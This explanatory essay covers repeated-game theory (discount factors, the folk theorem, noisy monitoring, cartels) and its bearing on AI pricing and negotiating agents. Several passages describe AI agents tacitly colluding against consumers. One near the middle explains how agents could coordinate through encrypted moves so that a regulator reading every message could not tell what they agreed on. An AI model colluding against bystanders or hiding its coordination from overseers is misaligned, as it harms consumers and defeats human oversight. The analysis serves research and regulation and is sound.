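# How patience and fast interaction change what AI agents can coordinate on

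## Repeated games, patience and self-enforcing agreements

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly, each learns something about what the others did before, and each cares to some degree about future rounds. Economists use the model to explain how people keep agreements that no court would enforce. For example, a supplier may keep sending good stock to regular customers, and two rival shops may keep their prices high without ever discussing it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, a set of MIT course slides, adds the examples of governments that need to be credible, informal insurance in poor economies and reciprocal altruism in evolutionary biology.

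The mechanism is the same in all of these cases. An agent that breaks the agreement gains now, but the others can punish it later. Whether it keeps the agreement therefore depends largely on how much it values the future and whether the others would find out about a breach.

Software now takes part in some of these relationships. Firms increasingly let AI-driven algorithms set their prices, and the same theory applies to an AI agent that negotiates or buys on somebody's behalf. Such agents can interact far more often than people do, and their builders can design them to give weight to outcomes over almost any time horizon. If this widens the range of agreements the agents can keep with one another, some of those agreements will benefit people and others will harm them.

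### One round

The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from a talk on AI agents by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*). Player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
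| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a standard letter: T = 3 (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R = 2 (reward) for mutual cooperation, P = 1 (punishment) for mutual defection, and S = 0 (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

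Game theorists call a pattern of play an equilibrium if no player gains by leaving it, given how the others would respond. "Self-enforcing agreement" means the same thing here, whether or not the players explicitly agreed to anything. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

### Many rounds

When the two players play the single-round game repeatedly, that game is called the stage game. A strategy is then a complete plan that specifies an action for every history of play a player might have seen, so a player can reward or punish the other for past conduct.

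The simplest such plan is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Whether two grim-trigger players will actually stick to cooperation depends on the effective discount factor, written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. The round after that gets weight δ², and so on. A player who keeps cooperating collects

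2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 3 once and then 1 in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is the one-round gain from cheating, and its denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from cheating divided by R − P. In this game, g is 1.

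We only need to check whether a player would gain by defecting in the first round. As long as nobody has defected, every later round looks the same as the first, so a player with no reason to defect now will have none later. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the players would actually carry it out. Grim trigger is credible because defecting is the best reply once each player expects the other to defect for ever. No other punishment would lower the threshold in this game, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, and grim trigger already holds them to that minimum.

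The threshold changes with the payoffs. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The formula then gives 1/3, because a defector still gains one point at first but loses more in each later round. The formula also applies to a market in which two firms sell an identical product at the same cost, an example from *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003). At a high shared price, each firm earns half of the joint profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes all of it for one round, and then a price war reduces both firms' profits to zero. Setting T = 1, R = 1/2 and P = 0 again gives a critical discount factor of 1/2. In this kind of tacit collusion, the fear of retaliation keeps prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

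Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium, however much they care about the future. Dal Bó and Fréchette criticise the common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it, and the Commission's report concedes that theory gives little indication of which equilibrium an industry will settle on. The problem gets worse as δ rises, because sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force on them, a result known as the folk theorem.

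### Endings

All of this assumed that another round might always follow. If both players instead know which round is the last, they both defect in it, because no later round can reward cooperation or punish defection. In the round before it, nothing they do can affect the last round, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Rasmusen (1992) stresses in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that this holds for any number of rounds, so long as the number is finite and known.

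A game in which each round has a one-in-eight chance of being the last goes on for eight rounds on average, but it is quite different from a game of exactly eight rounds. After seven rounds, the fixed game has one round left, while the random one, if it is still going, has eight more on average. Players in the random game never reach a round they know is the last. They discount future rounds because those rounds may not happen, and Rasmusen points out that a constant chance of ending has the same effect on play as a preference for money now over money later. This equivalence holds only if the chance stays reasonably steady. If it rises towards certainty, as the chance of dying does with age, the argument for cooperation fails.

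### What goes into the discount factor

The effective discount factor therefore mixes several things. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a common textbook version, δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the game stops after a round and r is the interest rate per round. This is fine as long as the length of a round never changes. To ask what happens when agents speed up, one needs calendar time in the formula:

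δ = exp(−(r + h)Δ).

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a payoff loses value to a player as it is delayed. Relationships end at a yearly rate h, so the average relationship lasts 1/h years. The period length Δ is the time in years between one chance to act and the next. The continuation probability, exp(−hΔ), is the chance that the relationship survives from one round to the next.

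Patience, a long horizon and speed each push δ towards 1 through a different term, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Patience is a low r, a long horizon (a lasting relationship) is a low h, and speed is a short Δ. To see how much it matters which one changes, suppose two firms meet once a year, discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and can expect their relationship to last one year.

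| Change from the starting point | r | h | Δ | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 1 | 1 year | 0.35 |
| Perfect patience | 0 | 1 | 1 year | 0.37 |
| Relationship lasts ten years on average | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 year | 0.86 |
| Monthly meetings | 0.05 | 1 | 1 month | 0.92 |

The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma above is 0.5. Perfect patience does not get these firms there, because a player who values next year's payoff in full still doubts that next year will come. Either of the other two changes is more than enough. (Shorter rounds also mean smaller stakes in each round, but they shrink T, R and P in the same proportion, so the threshold stays put.)

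*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026), a study of how parties build up binding agreements, uses a closely related formula, δ = (1 − β)exp(−ρΔt), where ρ is time preference, Δt is period length and β is the chance that the process breaks down in any one period. Impatient players, slow negotiations and fragile negotiations all give a low δ, and these causes cannot be distinguished within the model. Heitzig also says that δ approaches 1 as meetings become more frequent with ρ and β held fixed, and that automated negotiators can get close to this limit because their periods last seconds rather than years.

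Faster meetings bring δ close to 1 only if the risk of a breakdown depends on elapsed time, so that a meeting a second later carries almost none of it. If β is a fixed risk per meeting, δ cannot rise above 1 − β, however fast the agents meet. Speed therefore helps two agents that deal with each other until one of their owners changes supplier, which might happen on any day. But if a marketplace gives each agent a new partner after 60 per cent of transactions, δ cannot exceed 0.4, even at a thousand transactions a second.

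The terms should also be kept apart because the changes they describe can have different effects. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players hold their actions fixed, and a shorter delay before information reaches them. These changes are equivalent if the players see everything, but when observation is noisy, shortening the period or the delay can make cooperation harder.

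The two sources of discounting, impatience and the chance that the game ends, can be modeled separately. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) gives a patient player a discount factor that differs from the game's continuation probability, because the continuation probability also affects what newcomers believe about how long the game has been going on. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) notes that when discounting represents a random ending, players are often unsure how long their interaction will last, which is a reason to look for agreements that do not depend on the exact discount rate.

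### What the players see

Grim trigger works only if players notice defections. Monitoring refers to what players learn about each other's past actions. It is perfect if they see every action, and imperfect if they see only signals that depend partly on chance.

Markets provide examples of both kinds of imperfect monitoring that Wolitzky distinguishes. Monitoring is public but noisy when several firms choose how much to produce and then all see the same market price, which also moves with random demand. If each firm instead sets a price and then sees only its own sales, monitoring is private. Low sales might mean that a rival has secretly cut its price or only that demand was weak, and the rival doesn't know how much the firm sold. Posting prices on a website brings monitoring much closer to perfect, at least for rivals whose software reads the page.

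### The same terms for an AI agent

For an AI agent, r, h and Δ are mostly design choices, possibly made by different people, whereas a human player has to take them partly as given.

An agent's discount rate depends first on the objective its owner sets. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a firm that can borrow freely at interest rate R has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R), and an agent that faithfully maximises the firm's value would have the same discount factor. An agent whose owner scores it on this week's revenue would act far less patiently than the firm. An agent built on a large language model may show a level of patience that nobody chose and that only experiments can measure.

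It is harder to determine when a relationship ends, because it can outlast the software. Even if owners replace software often, h may be low. Two airlines may remain rivals through ten generations of pricing software, and their relationship continues if each new version takes over the old one's records and rules. It ends when an agent moves to other partners or its successor starts afresh. An agent with an announced shutdown date and no successor faces a known last round. An agent might also cheat and return under another name. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests rules against collusion in simulated markets, lists this fluidity of identity among the open problems for such rules.

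The period length is the time between an agent's chances to act, which may differ from the time between its checks on what the others have done. If a program could change its price every second but checks its rivals' prices only once a day, a rival that cheats can profit for a full day before the program responds.

The formula has no term for memory, but the construction depends on it. Grim trigger needs only a record of whether anyone has ever defected, but that record has to last. Conitzer's talk describes two cases in which a self-driving car is sold. In the first, the car's data is erased but its objective stays the same, so it might lose the record of a defection it would still have reason to punish. In the second, the car keeps its data but begins to act for its new owner, so it may no longer have a reason to punish the defections on record.

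### Owners, counterparts and bystanders

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma benefits both players, but the payoff table doesn't include effects on anyone else. With AI agents, it helps to distinguish three positions a person can occupy: the owner, for whom the agent acts; the counterparty, meaning the person or firm behind the other agent; and the bystander, who has no move in the game but is harmed by what the players settle on.

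When AI agents set prices for two rival petrol stations, both owners benefit from an understanding to keep prices high. Drivers are bystanders to that understanding, even though they buy the fuel. Conitzer and Oesterheld generally aim to help AI systems cooperate, but they name pricing as a case where people should want them not to. An agreement between a station and its fuel supplier, in which the station pays promptly and the supplier delivers what it promised, has the same game structure, but drivers probably gain from it.

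Owners and counterparts can lose as well. A self-enforcing agreement may leave one side only slightly better off than open conflict would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation at the expense of one or more other parties, and extends the term to AI agents whose interests are compatible but whose joint goal people would reject. The losers could then include the agents' own owners. *Institutional AI* mentions distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as another open problem, and the arithmetic above shows one reason it is difficult. The only payoffs in the condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) are the players' own, so two agreements that give the players the same payoffs are equally easy to keep, whatever they do to everyone else.

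Bystanders can sometimes protect themselves, though, by lowering δ. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among the manufacturers. Its large, infrequent auctions raised the immediate profit from undercutting and, by lengthening Δ, delayed retaliation.

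## Theory when every move is seen

Grim trigger sustains one particular agreement. The folk theorem describes all the agreements that patient players could sustain if each sees exactly what the others did. It got its name because game theorists knew some version of it long before anyone published a proof.

### The theorem

Payoffs are feasible if the players can average them over time with some mixture of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, players who take turns exploiting each other alternate between 3 and 0, so 1.5 each is feasible. A player's floor, or minimax payoff, is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The floor in this game is 1.

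Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that, for any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its floor, some equilibrium delivers exactly those payoffs on average once the effective discount factor δ is close enough to 1. The threats that sustain this equilibrium are credible after any history, even one in which a player has cheated. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players' interests differ enough for the group to reward one without rewarding another.

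The economist James Friedman had proved a narrower version in 1971, using a simpler threat that everyone will play the one-round equilibrium forever after any breach. This threat is credible for the same reason as grim trigger, but it only supports outcomes that every player prefers to that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this restriction rules out no additional outcomes, because the one-round equilibrium already gives both players their floor payoff.

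In other games, relying on Friedman's threat rules out many agreements. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 120 minus their total output (but never below zero), and production is free. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes 40 units, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. Now suppose the firms agree that one will lead by making 60 units and the other will follow with 30. The price is then 30, so the leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900. Friedman's threat can't support this agreement, because the follower would earn more under the punishment (1,600) than under the agreement (900). Fudenberg and Maskin give this kind of leader-follower outcome as an example that the 1971 result doesn't cover. Their own theorem does cover it, because either firm can produce enough to drive the price, and therefore the other's profit, to zero.

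### How the threats work

In the easiest proof, the players punish a cheat by holding it to its floor payoff forever. When δ is close to 1, this loss outweighs any one-round gain from cheating. But punishing may hurt the punisher too. A firm that floods the market forever earns nothing itself, so its rival has little reason to believe the threat.

Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is a short punishment that both must complete before returning to the agreement. In the example, the leader's best way to cheat is to make 45 units instead of 60, which raises its profit from 1,800 to 2,025. The follower can't gain by cheating, because 30 units is already its best reply to 60. If the leader cheats, both firms make 120 units for one round, and the price falls to zero. They then go back to 60 and 30. If either firm fails to make 120 units in the punishment round, that round starts again.

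Neither firm gains by refusing to flood the market, because the other firm's output is enough to push the price to zero and refusing postpones the return to profit. If the leader breaks the agreement, it gains 225 now and loses 1,800 in the next round. The threat of a one-round price war therefore keeps the leader in the agreement whenever δ is at least 1/8, which Friedman's permanent punishment could not do.

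With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that holds every player to its floor at once, so the punishers need a different reason to carry out the punishment. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, the others hold the cheat to its floor until it has lost what it gained by cheating. Everyone then moves to a new permanent arrangement that gives each punisher a small bonus and the cheat none. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses its bonus.

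Bonuses for punishers only work if the group can give them without also rewarding the cheat. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample in which three players each choose one of two actions. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to a floor of 0 by choosing different actions, but they also get 0, and any later reward for them also rewards the third player. As a result, no equilibrium with credible threats gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are. AI agents that all maximise the same objective would be in a similar position. They would have little to threaten one another with, though they would also have less reason to cheat.

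Agents in a large marketplace may see only the moves of those they deal with directly. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who observe and send messages only to their neighbours in a network. Under the usual condition on payoffs, the folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any single player. Otherwise, one player could be the only link between two groups and could block or falsify news of a breach.

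Players who see every move may still not see the plan behind it. The harshest punishment sometimes requires a punisher to randomise, and the others see only the resulting action. Fudenberg and Maskin adjust the punisher's later payoffs so that it does equally well whichever action it takes. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* points out that these adjustments must fit the exact discount factor, which the players may not know. If strategies have to work for every sufficiently high δ, a folk theorem still holds, but the floor on payoffs may be higher. Players also have trouble detecting cheating when the agreement itself involves randomising. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) have each player continually test the others' moves statistically and punish permanently once the evidence of cheating is strong enough. They recover a version of the folk theorem, with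 equilibrium conditions that disregard some very unlikely histories.

### The prisoner's dilemma as δ rises

For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the feasible payoff pairs that leave neither player below the floor form a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2, 2), (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5).

Below δ = 1/2, constant defection is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma with this threshold to show that the set of equilibria can grow abruptly, with many new ones appearing at exactly 1/2. In our game, the equilibria at 1/2 cover the whole region, provided the players can also base their choices on a coin toss they all see.

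The corner (2.5, 1) shows why. Suppose that B cooperates while A defects in the first round, and that both cooperate from then on. If either departs from this, both defect for ever. At δ = 1/2, B's payoffs of 0, 2, 2, … are worth 2 in total. Defecting from the start would bring 1, 1, 1, …, which is also worth 2, so B has no reason to refuse. A's payoffs of 3, 2, 2, … are worth 5, the same as 2.5 in every round. The corner (1, 2.5) works the same way with the players swapped, and a coin toss before the first round gives any mixture of the corners. At higher values of δ the region stays the same size, but B must cooperate while A defects more often to keep B's average at 1.

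The lopsided agreements don't always become possible at the same δ as the fair one. If cooperating with a defector paid −2 instead of 0, B would accept the same first round only if δ were at least 3/4, while equal cooperation would still need a δ of only 1/2.

### Patience and speed

When everyone sees every move, the period length Δ affects these results only through δ = exp(−(r + h)Δ). Since δ depends only on the product of r + h and Δ, halving the period length has the same effect as halving r + h.

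This treats payoffs as flows. A petrol station, for example, earns money all day, and Δ determines only how long it must wait to change its price.

Take the two firms from the previous section, with r = 0.05 and h = 1 per year. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs exp(−1.05Δ) ≥ 1/2, so Δ can be at most ln 2/1.05 = 0.66 years, or about 7.9 months. With yearly rounds, the firms could cooperate only if they brought r + h down from 1.05 to 0.69.

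Faster rounds also let an agreement hold against much larger temptations to cheat. If g is again the one-round gain from cheating divided by the loss from a round of punishment, grim trigger deters cheating as long as g is at most δ/(1 − δ).

| Time between moves | δ | Largest g that grim trigger deters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 11 |
| 1 day | 0.997 | 347 |
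| 1 hour | 0.9999 | 8,300 |
| 1 second | 0.99999997 | 30 million |

If cheating for one round gains 999 times what a round of punishment costs, the critical discount factor is 0.999 and the firms must be able to respond within about 8.3 hours, which would be hard for managers who meet once a week but easy for pricing software.

Patience and speed are no longer equivalent if the gain from cheating is a lump sum. Suppose cooperation is worth $100,000 a year more to an agent than conflict, again with r + h = 1.05. Losing it permanently costs the agent at most $100,000/1.05, or about $95,000. If the agent can empty a shared account of $200,000 in a single move, it gains even if its partner retaliates a millisecond later. Faster retaliation shortens the time during which a cheat profits, so it doesn't deter a theft completed in one move. A longer relationship would help, because with h = 0.1 the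 loss rises to about $667,000.

### Known endings

An uncertain end only lowers the discount factor δ, whereas a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Speed alone does not prevent this, because backward induction applies equally to the 86,400 one-second rounds in a day. But the argument requires every player to pursue even very small gains and to be certain that the others will do the same. Relaxing either requirement restores most of the cooperation.

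Suppose first that players will settle for a payoff very close to the best they could get. In our prisoner's dilemma, say B plans to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. A's exact best reply is to start defecting one round before B does. If A instead cooperates until it has seen B defect, it gets 2 rather than 3 in the round before B's first defection, and 0 rather than 1 in the next. Whichever round B chose, A loses two points in total, out of roughly 170,000 over a day of one-second rounds. If A defected an hour too early, it would lose about 3,600.

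Radner (1980) introduced this reasoning for cartels in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. If firms accept payoffs slightly below their best, and the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel can last for any given length of time. Daniel Friedman and Oprea (2012) extend the argument to players who react after a short lag in *A Continuous Dilemma*. The loss from cooperating to the end is then proportional to the lag, so it is almost zero when reactions are very fast.

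Whether this applies to AI agents probably depends on how they choose their actions. An agent that learns from noisy sales data would struggle to detect a loss of two points in 170,000. But cooperation could still unravel between agents that reason exactly about a known deadline and expect each other to do the same.

A little doubt about the other player has a similar effect, even when both optimise exactly. Suppose each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is committed to grim trigger, come what may. With n rounds left, a player who defects gets at most 3 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 2 altogether. A player who follows grim trigger gets 2n if the other is committed and at least n − 1 if not. Cooperating is better when

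0.01 × 2n + 0.99 × (n − 1) > n + 2,

which means n > 299. This follows a proof by Fudenberg and Maskin, and it gives an equilibrium in which both cooperate until about 300 rounds remain, however long the whole game is. With monthly rounds, the last 300 take 25 years, which is longer than most business relationships. With one-second rounds they take five minutes.

Benoît and Krishna (1998) use a single result to derive the folk theorems for finite games, infinite games, approximate optimisers and players with doubts. In each case, the players need a final stretch of play in which they still have something to lose.

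Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, remove the rounds altogether by modeling continuous time as a grid of moments that becomes infinitely fine. Backward induction then cannot start, because no moment comes immediately before the last one. According to Friedman and Oprea, if players in games like the prisoner's dilemma discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, the only remaining outcome is full cooperation throughout. Simon and Stinchcombe also show that any sufficiently fine grid has an approximate equilibrium close to the continuous-time one. For agents that move in very short but separate rounds, the result still relies on near-optimal play.

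Bergin and MacLeod reach a different conclusion in a 1993 continuous-time model, which Friedman and Oprea describe. They make players hold each action for a minimum time, then let that time shrink to zero. They get the full range of folk-theorem outcomes, including constant defection. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether very fast reactions select cooperation or only permit it, and Friedman and Oprea studied the question in the laboratory.

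### Which agreement?

The folk theorem doesn't determine which agreement the players will reach. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* notes that theory typically can't rule out any combination of actions.

The range includes bad outcomes for the players as well as good ones. In the quantity-setting market, two sufficiently patient firms could hold the price at 60 and earn 1,800 each. They could also end up in an equilibrium where both overproduce and earn close to nothing, which is worse for them than the one-round equilibrium and much better for their customers. Firms would prefer the high price, but the theorem doesn't show that they will get it.

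### Can the players find an equilibrium?

An equilibrium may exist and still be too hard to compute. In the early 2000s, Littman and Stone turned the folk theorem into a fast algorithm for two-player games. But Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that with three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game is as hard as finding one in a one-round game with one player fewer. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for such one-round games, even with two players, and most doubt that one exists.

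The proof starts with any two-player game and adds an onlooker, the kibitzer. In every round the kibitzer picks one of the players and names another action that this player could have taken. If that action would have paid more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have paid less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Everyone can guarantee an average of zero, and the payoffs always sum to zero, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly zero. Threats are useless because no punishment can push a player's average below zero. The two original players can avoid losing money to the kibitzer only by playing a one-round equilibrium of their own game. A fast method for finding equilibria in three-player repeated games would therefore also find them in two-player one-round games.

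Borgs and colleagues also show that the punishment itself can be hard to work out. They build a three-player game in which the harshest punishment two players can inflict on the third depends on whether a network has a valid three-colouring. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is a classic hard problem.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that if computing power is limited, the limit should also apply to players looking for profitable ways to cheat, and that players should be able to remember earlier computations. With these two changes, and assuming that secure public-key encryption exists, they give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game.

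In their equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of actions until someone departs from it. The others then use their moves in the game to send one another encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to generate a shared stream of apparently random actions, which they play for ever to punish the cheat. The cheat sees every move but can't predict the next one. Punishments coordinated in secret are harsher and much easier to compute than those in which each punisher randomises alone. Halpern and colleagues also construct a version with credible threats, in which punishments are shorter and the players change their encryption keys regularly.

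This reply matters especially for AI agents, because software can keep a secret key and carry out an encryption protocol exactly. The agents would not need a separate channel to communicate. A regulator who could read every message between them and see every price they set might still be unable to tell what they had agreed on.

The original hardness result is also about the worst case. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that algorithms can often solve games with three or more players quickly in practice. Hardness could still obstruct agents in an unfamiliar game with many parties and no obvious place to start. But firms that set prices in an established market usually know what ordinary competition looks like, and Friedman's threat requires only a return to it.

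## Theory when moves are seen through noise

The results so far assume that every player sees every move, but many agents won't. For example, a pricing agent that sees only its own falling sales has to decide how much evidence of cheating justifies retaliation. If it retaliates too readily, it punishes partners who kept the agreement, but if it waits until it is nearly certain, it makes cheating profitable.

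Under perfect monitoring, halving r + h has the same effect as halving the length of a round. When monitoring is noisy, the two effects differ because a shorter round also provides less evidence.

### Complaints and orders

Pearce and colleagues showed this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two partners who can't see each other's effort. Both see the same signal, which arrives at random moments at a rate that depends on what they do. The signal is bad news if cheating makes it more frequent, like a customer complaint, and good news if cooperation makes it more frequent, like a new order. The partners always behave alike, so the only punishment is for both to stop cooperating.

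Mistaken punishments limit what such partners can earn. Let p be the chance that one round's signals trigger punishment although both cooperated, and q the chance if one of them cheated. Cheating raises the risk of punishment by q − p. To outweigh the one-round gain T − R, the punishment must therefore cost a player at least (T − R)/(q − p). Honest partners suffer it with probability p in every round, so their average payoff is at most

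R − (T − R) × p/(q − p).

In this example, the payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, now as yearly flows. On average, one complaint a year arrives if both partners cooperate and five if one cheats. In the good-news version, five orders a year arrive on average if both cooperate and one if either cheats. The table shows the highest payoff each partner can get when both use the best possible trigger. Full cooperation gives each partner 2, and constant defection gives 1. The one-year and ten-year relationships are those of the two firms from earlier, with r + h equal to 1.05 and 0.15.

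| Length of a round | Complaints, one-year relationship | Complaints, ten-year relationship | Orders, ten-year relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 3 months | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 1 month | 1.80 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.00 |

When complaints are the signal, the ten-year pair does better than the one-year pair at every speed. Pearce and colleagues proved more generally that a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation.

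Shorter rounds can help or hurt cooperation. The one-year pair can't cooperate at all with yearly rounds, because its δ is only 0.35. Quarterly rounds help it a great deal, but it loses part of that gain when the rounds get shorter still. The ten-year pair is already patient enough for yearly rounds, so shorter rounds only reduce its cooperation. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern, in which shorter rounds reduce cooperation once the interest rate is small.

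The ten-year pair loses because its evidence gets weaker. The chance of four or more complaints in a year is 2 per cent if both partners cooperate and 73 per cent if one cheats. Patient partners can wait for evidence at least that strong and rarely punish by mistake. There is almost never more than one complaint in a day, and one complaint is only five times as likely when somebody is cheating. As rounds get shorter, the best payoff falls towards 2 − 1/(5 − 1) = 1.75, however patient the partners are.

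Cooperation is harder to sustain when partners watch for good news, here the arrival of an order, than when they watch for bad news. On any single day, the only possible sign of cheating is that no order arrives. This happens on 98.6 per cent of days if both partners cooperate and on 99.7 per cent if one cheats, so any punishment triggered by it would fall on honest partners almost as often as on cheats. In this example, once rounds are shorter than about nine weeks, partners cannot sustain cooperation, however patient they are.

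### Why batches help

The length of a round in the table sets both how long a partner must stick with an action and how long it waits for news. Pearce and colleagues separated the two and found that faster reporting also hurts cooperation when the interest rate is small.

If the ten-year partners can change their effort every day but learn the number of complaints only once a year, they can sustain a payoff of about 1.92, compared with 1.78 with daily reports. They don't quite reach 2.00 because a partner can now shirk for a single day, which barely changes the yearly count.

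Someone has to withhold the news from the players, though, because agreeing to ignore it until the end of the year isn't enough. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) explain why in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, using two firms that secretly choose how much to produce and watch the market price. Suppose the firms agree to start a price war only if the average price over two periods is low. After a high price in the first period, a firm knows that a price war has become unlikely, so it overproduces in the second. After a low price, both firms cut back to avoid the war, so a firm that overproduced in the first period bears only part of the cost of bringing the average back up. Both firms foresee this and overproduce from the start.

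### A cartel that watches the market price

Collusion can disappear when firms monitor each other through a market price. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, the price depends on two firms' total output plus random noise that accumulates steadily over time. If the price falls low enough, the firms start a price war, a scheme that Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. As the time between production decisions shrinks to zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the competitive level.

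The result needs three conditions. Information must arrive continuously, without sudden revealing events. The firms must be able to respond to it quickly. And the price must depend only on total output, so that firms cannot tell from it which of them overproduced.

In the paper's numerical example, the expected price is 1 minus total output, production is free, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year. If the firms split the monopoly output, the price averages 0.5. A firm that cheats as profitably as it can in one round lowers the average to 0.375. The yearly average price has a standard deviation of 0.03, so a year of cheating lowers it by about four standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The daily average has a standard deviation of 0.57, so a day of cheating lowers it by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

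A shorter round also helps the cartel by reducing what a firm can gain from cheating before the others respond, but the loss of evidence matters more when rounds are very short. If rounds become a quarter as long, the gain from cheating for one round also falls to a quarter, but the price shift, measured in standard deviations, only halves. For a trigger just strong enough to deter cheating, the probability of a false alarm per round then shrinks roughly with the square root of the round's length, so it falls by about half. With four times as many rounds, mistaken price wars become about twice as frequent. As rounds get shorter still, these price wars eventually wipe out everything the firms gain from colluding.

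At 100 decisions a year, the firms can earn at most 1.5 per cent more than competitive profit, compared with 12.5 per cent more under full collusion. Profits are highest at an intermediate speed, as they were for the one-year pair in the table.

Collusion collapses even when it is easy to see whether the cartel is succeeding. In a version of the model where the price moves gradually around its long-run level, one can tell from the current price whether the firms are colluding. They still can't sustain collusion, because each firm's decision at any moment has too small an effect on the next price movement.

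The order in which patience and speed change matters here. If the length of a round stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms approach full collusion. They can punish so severely that they need to do so only after extremely low prices, which almost never occur when every firm keeps to the agreement. If the interest rate stays fixed and the rounds shrink, the gains from collusion disappear.

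### Whether the signals show who cheated

A price war hurts every firm, including those that kept the agreement. If firms knew who had cheated, they could make that firm compensate the others, and no profit would be lost to a mistake. The third condition rules this out because extra output from either firm lowers the price by the same amount. Any payment rule that makes one firm want a high price therefore gives the other an equal reason to want a low one. When Sannikov and Skrzypacz add the two firms' incentive conditions together, the payments cancel, leaving the same condition as for a price war.

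The lysine cartel of the 1990s, whose members made an amino acid used in animal feed, shows how much this can matter in practice. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the members first tried to defend a target price, and failed. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed the American company ADM for the low prices. ADM was in fact overproducing, but one of its executives replied that one could point a lot of fingers. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The members now had data on each company instead of a single price, and they received it in monthly batches.

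*Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) studies a related model in which firms' prices are secret and their sales are public. Punishments that treat all firms alike don't sustain collusion there either, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that punishments that treat firms differently according to their sales do.

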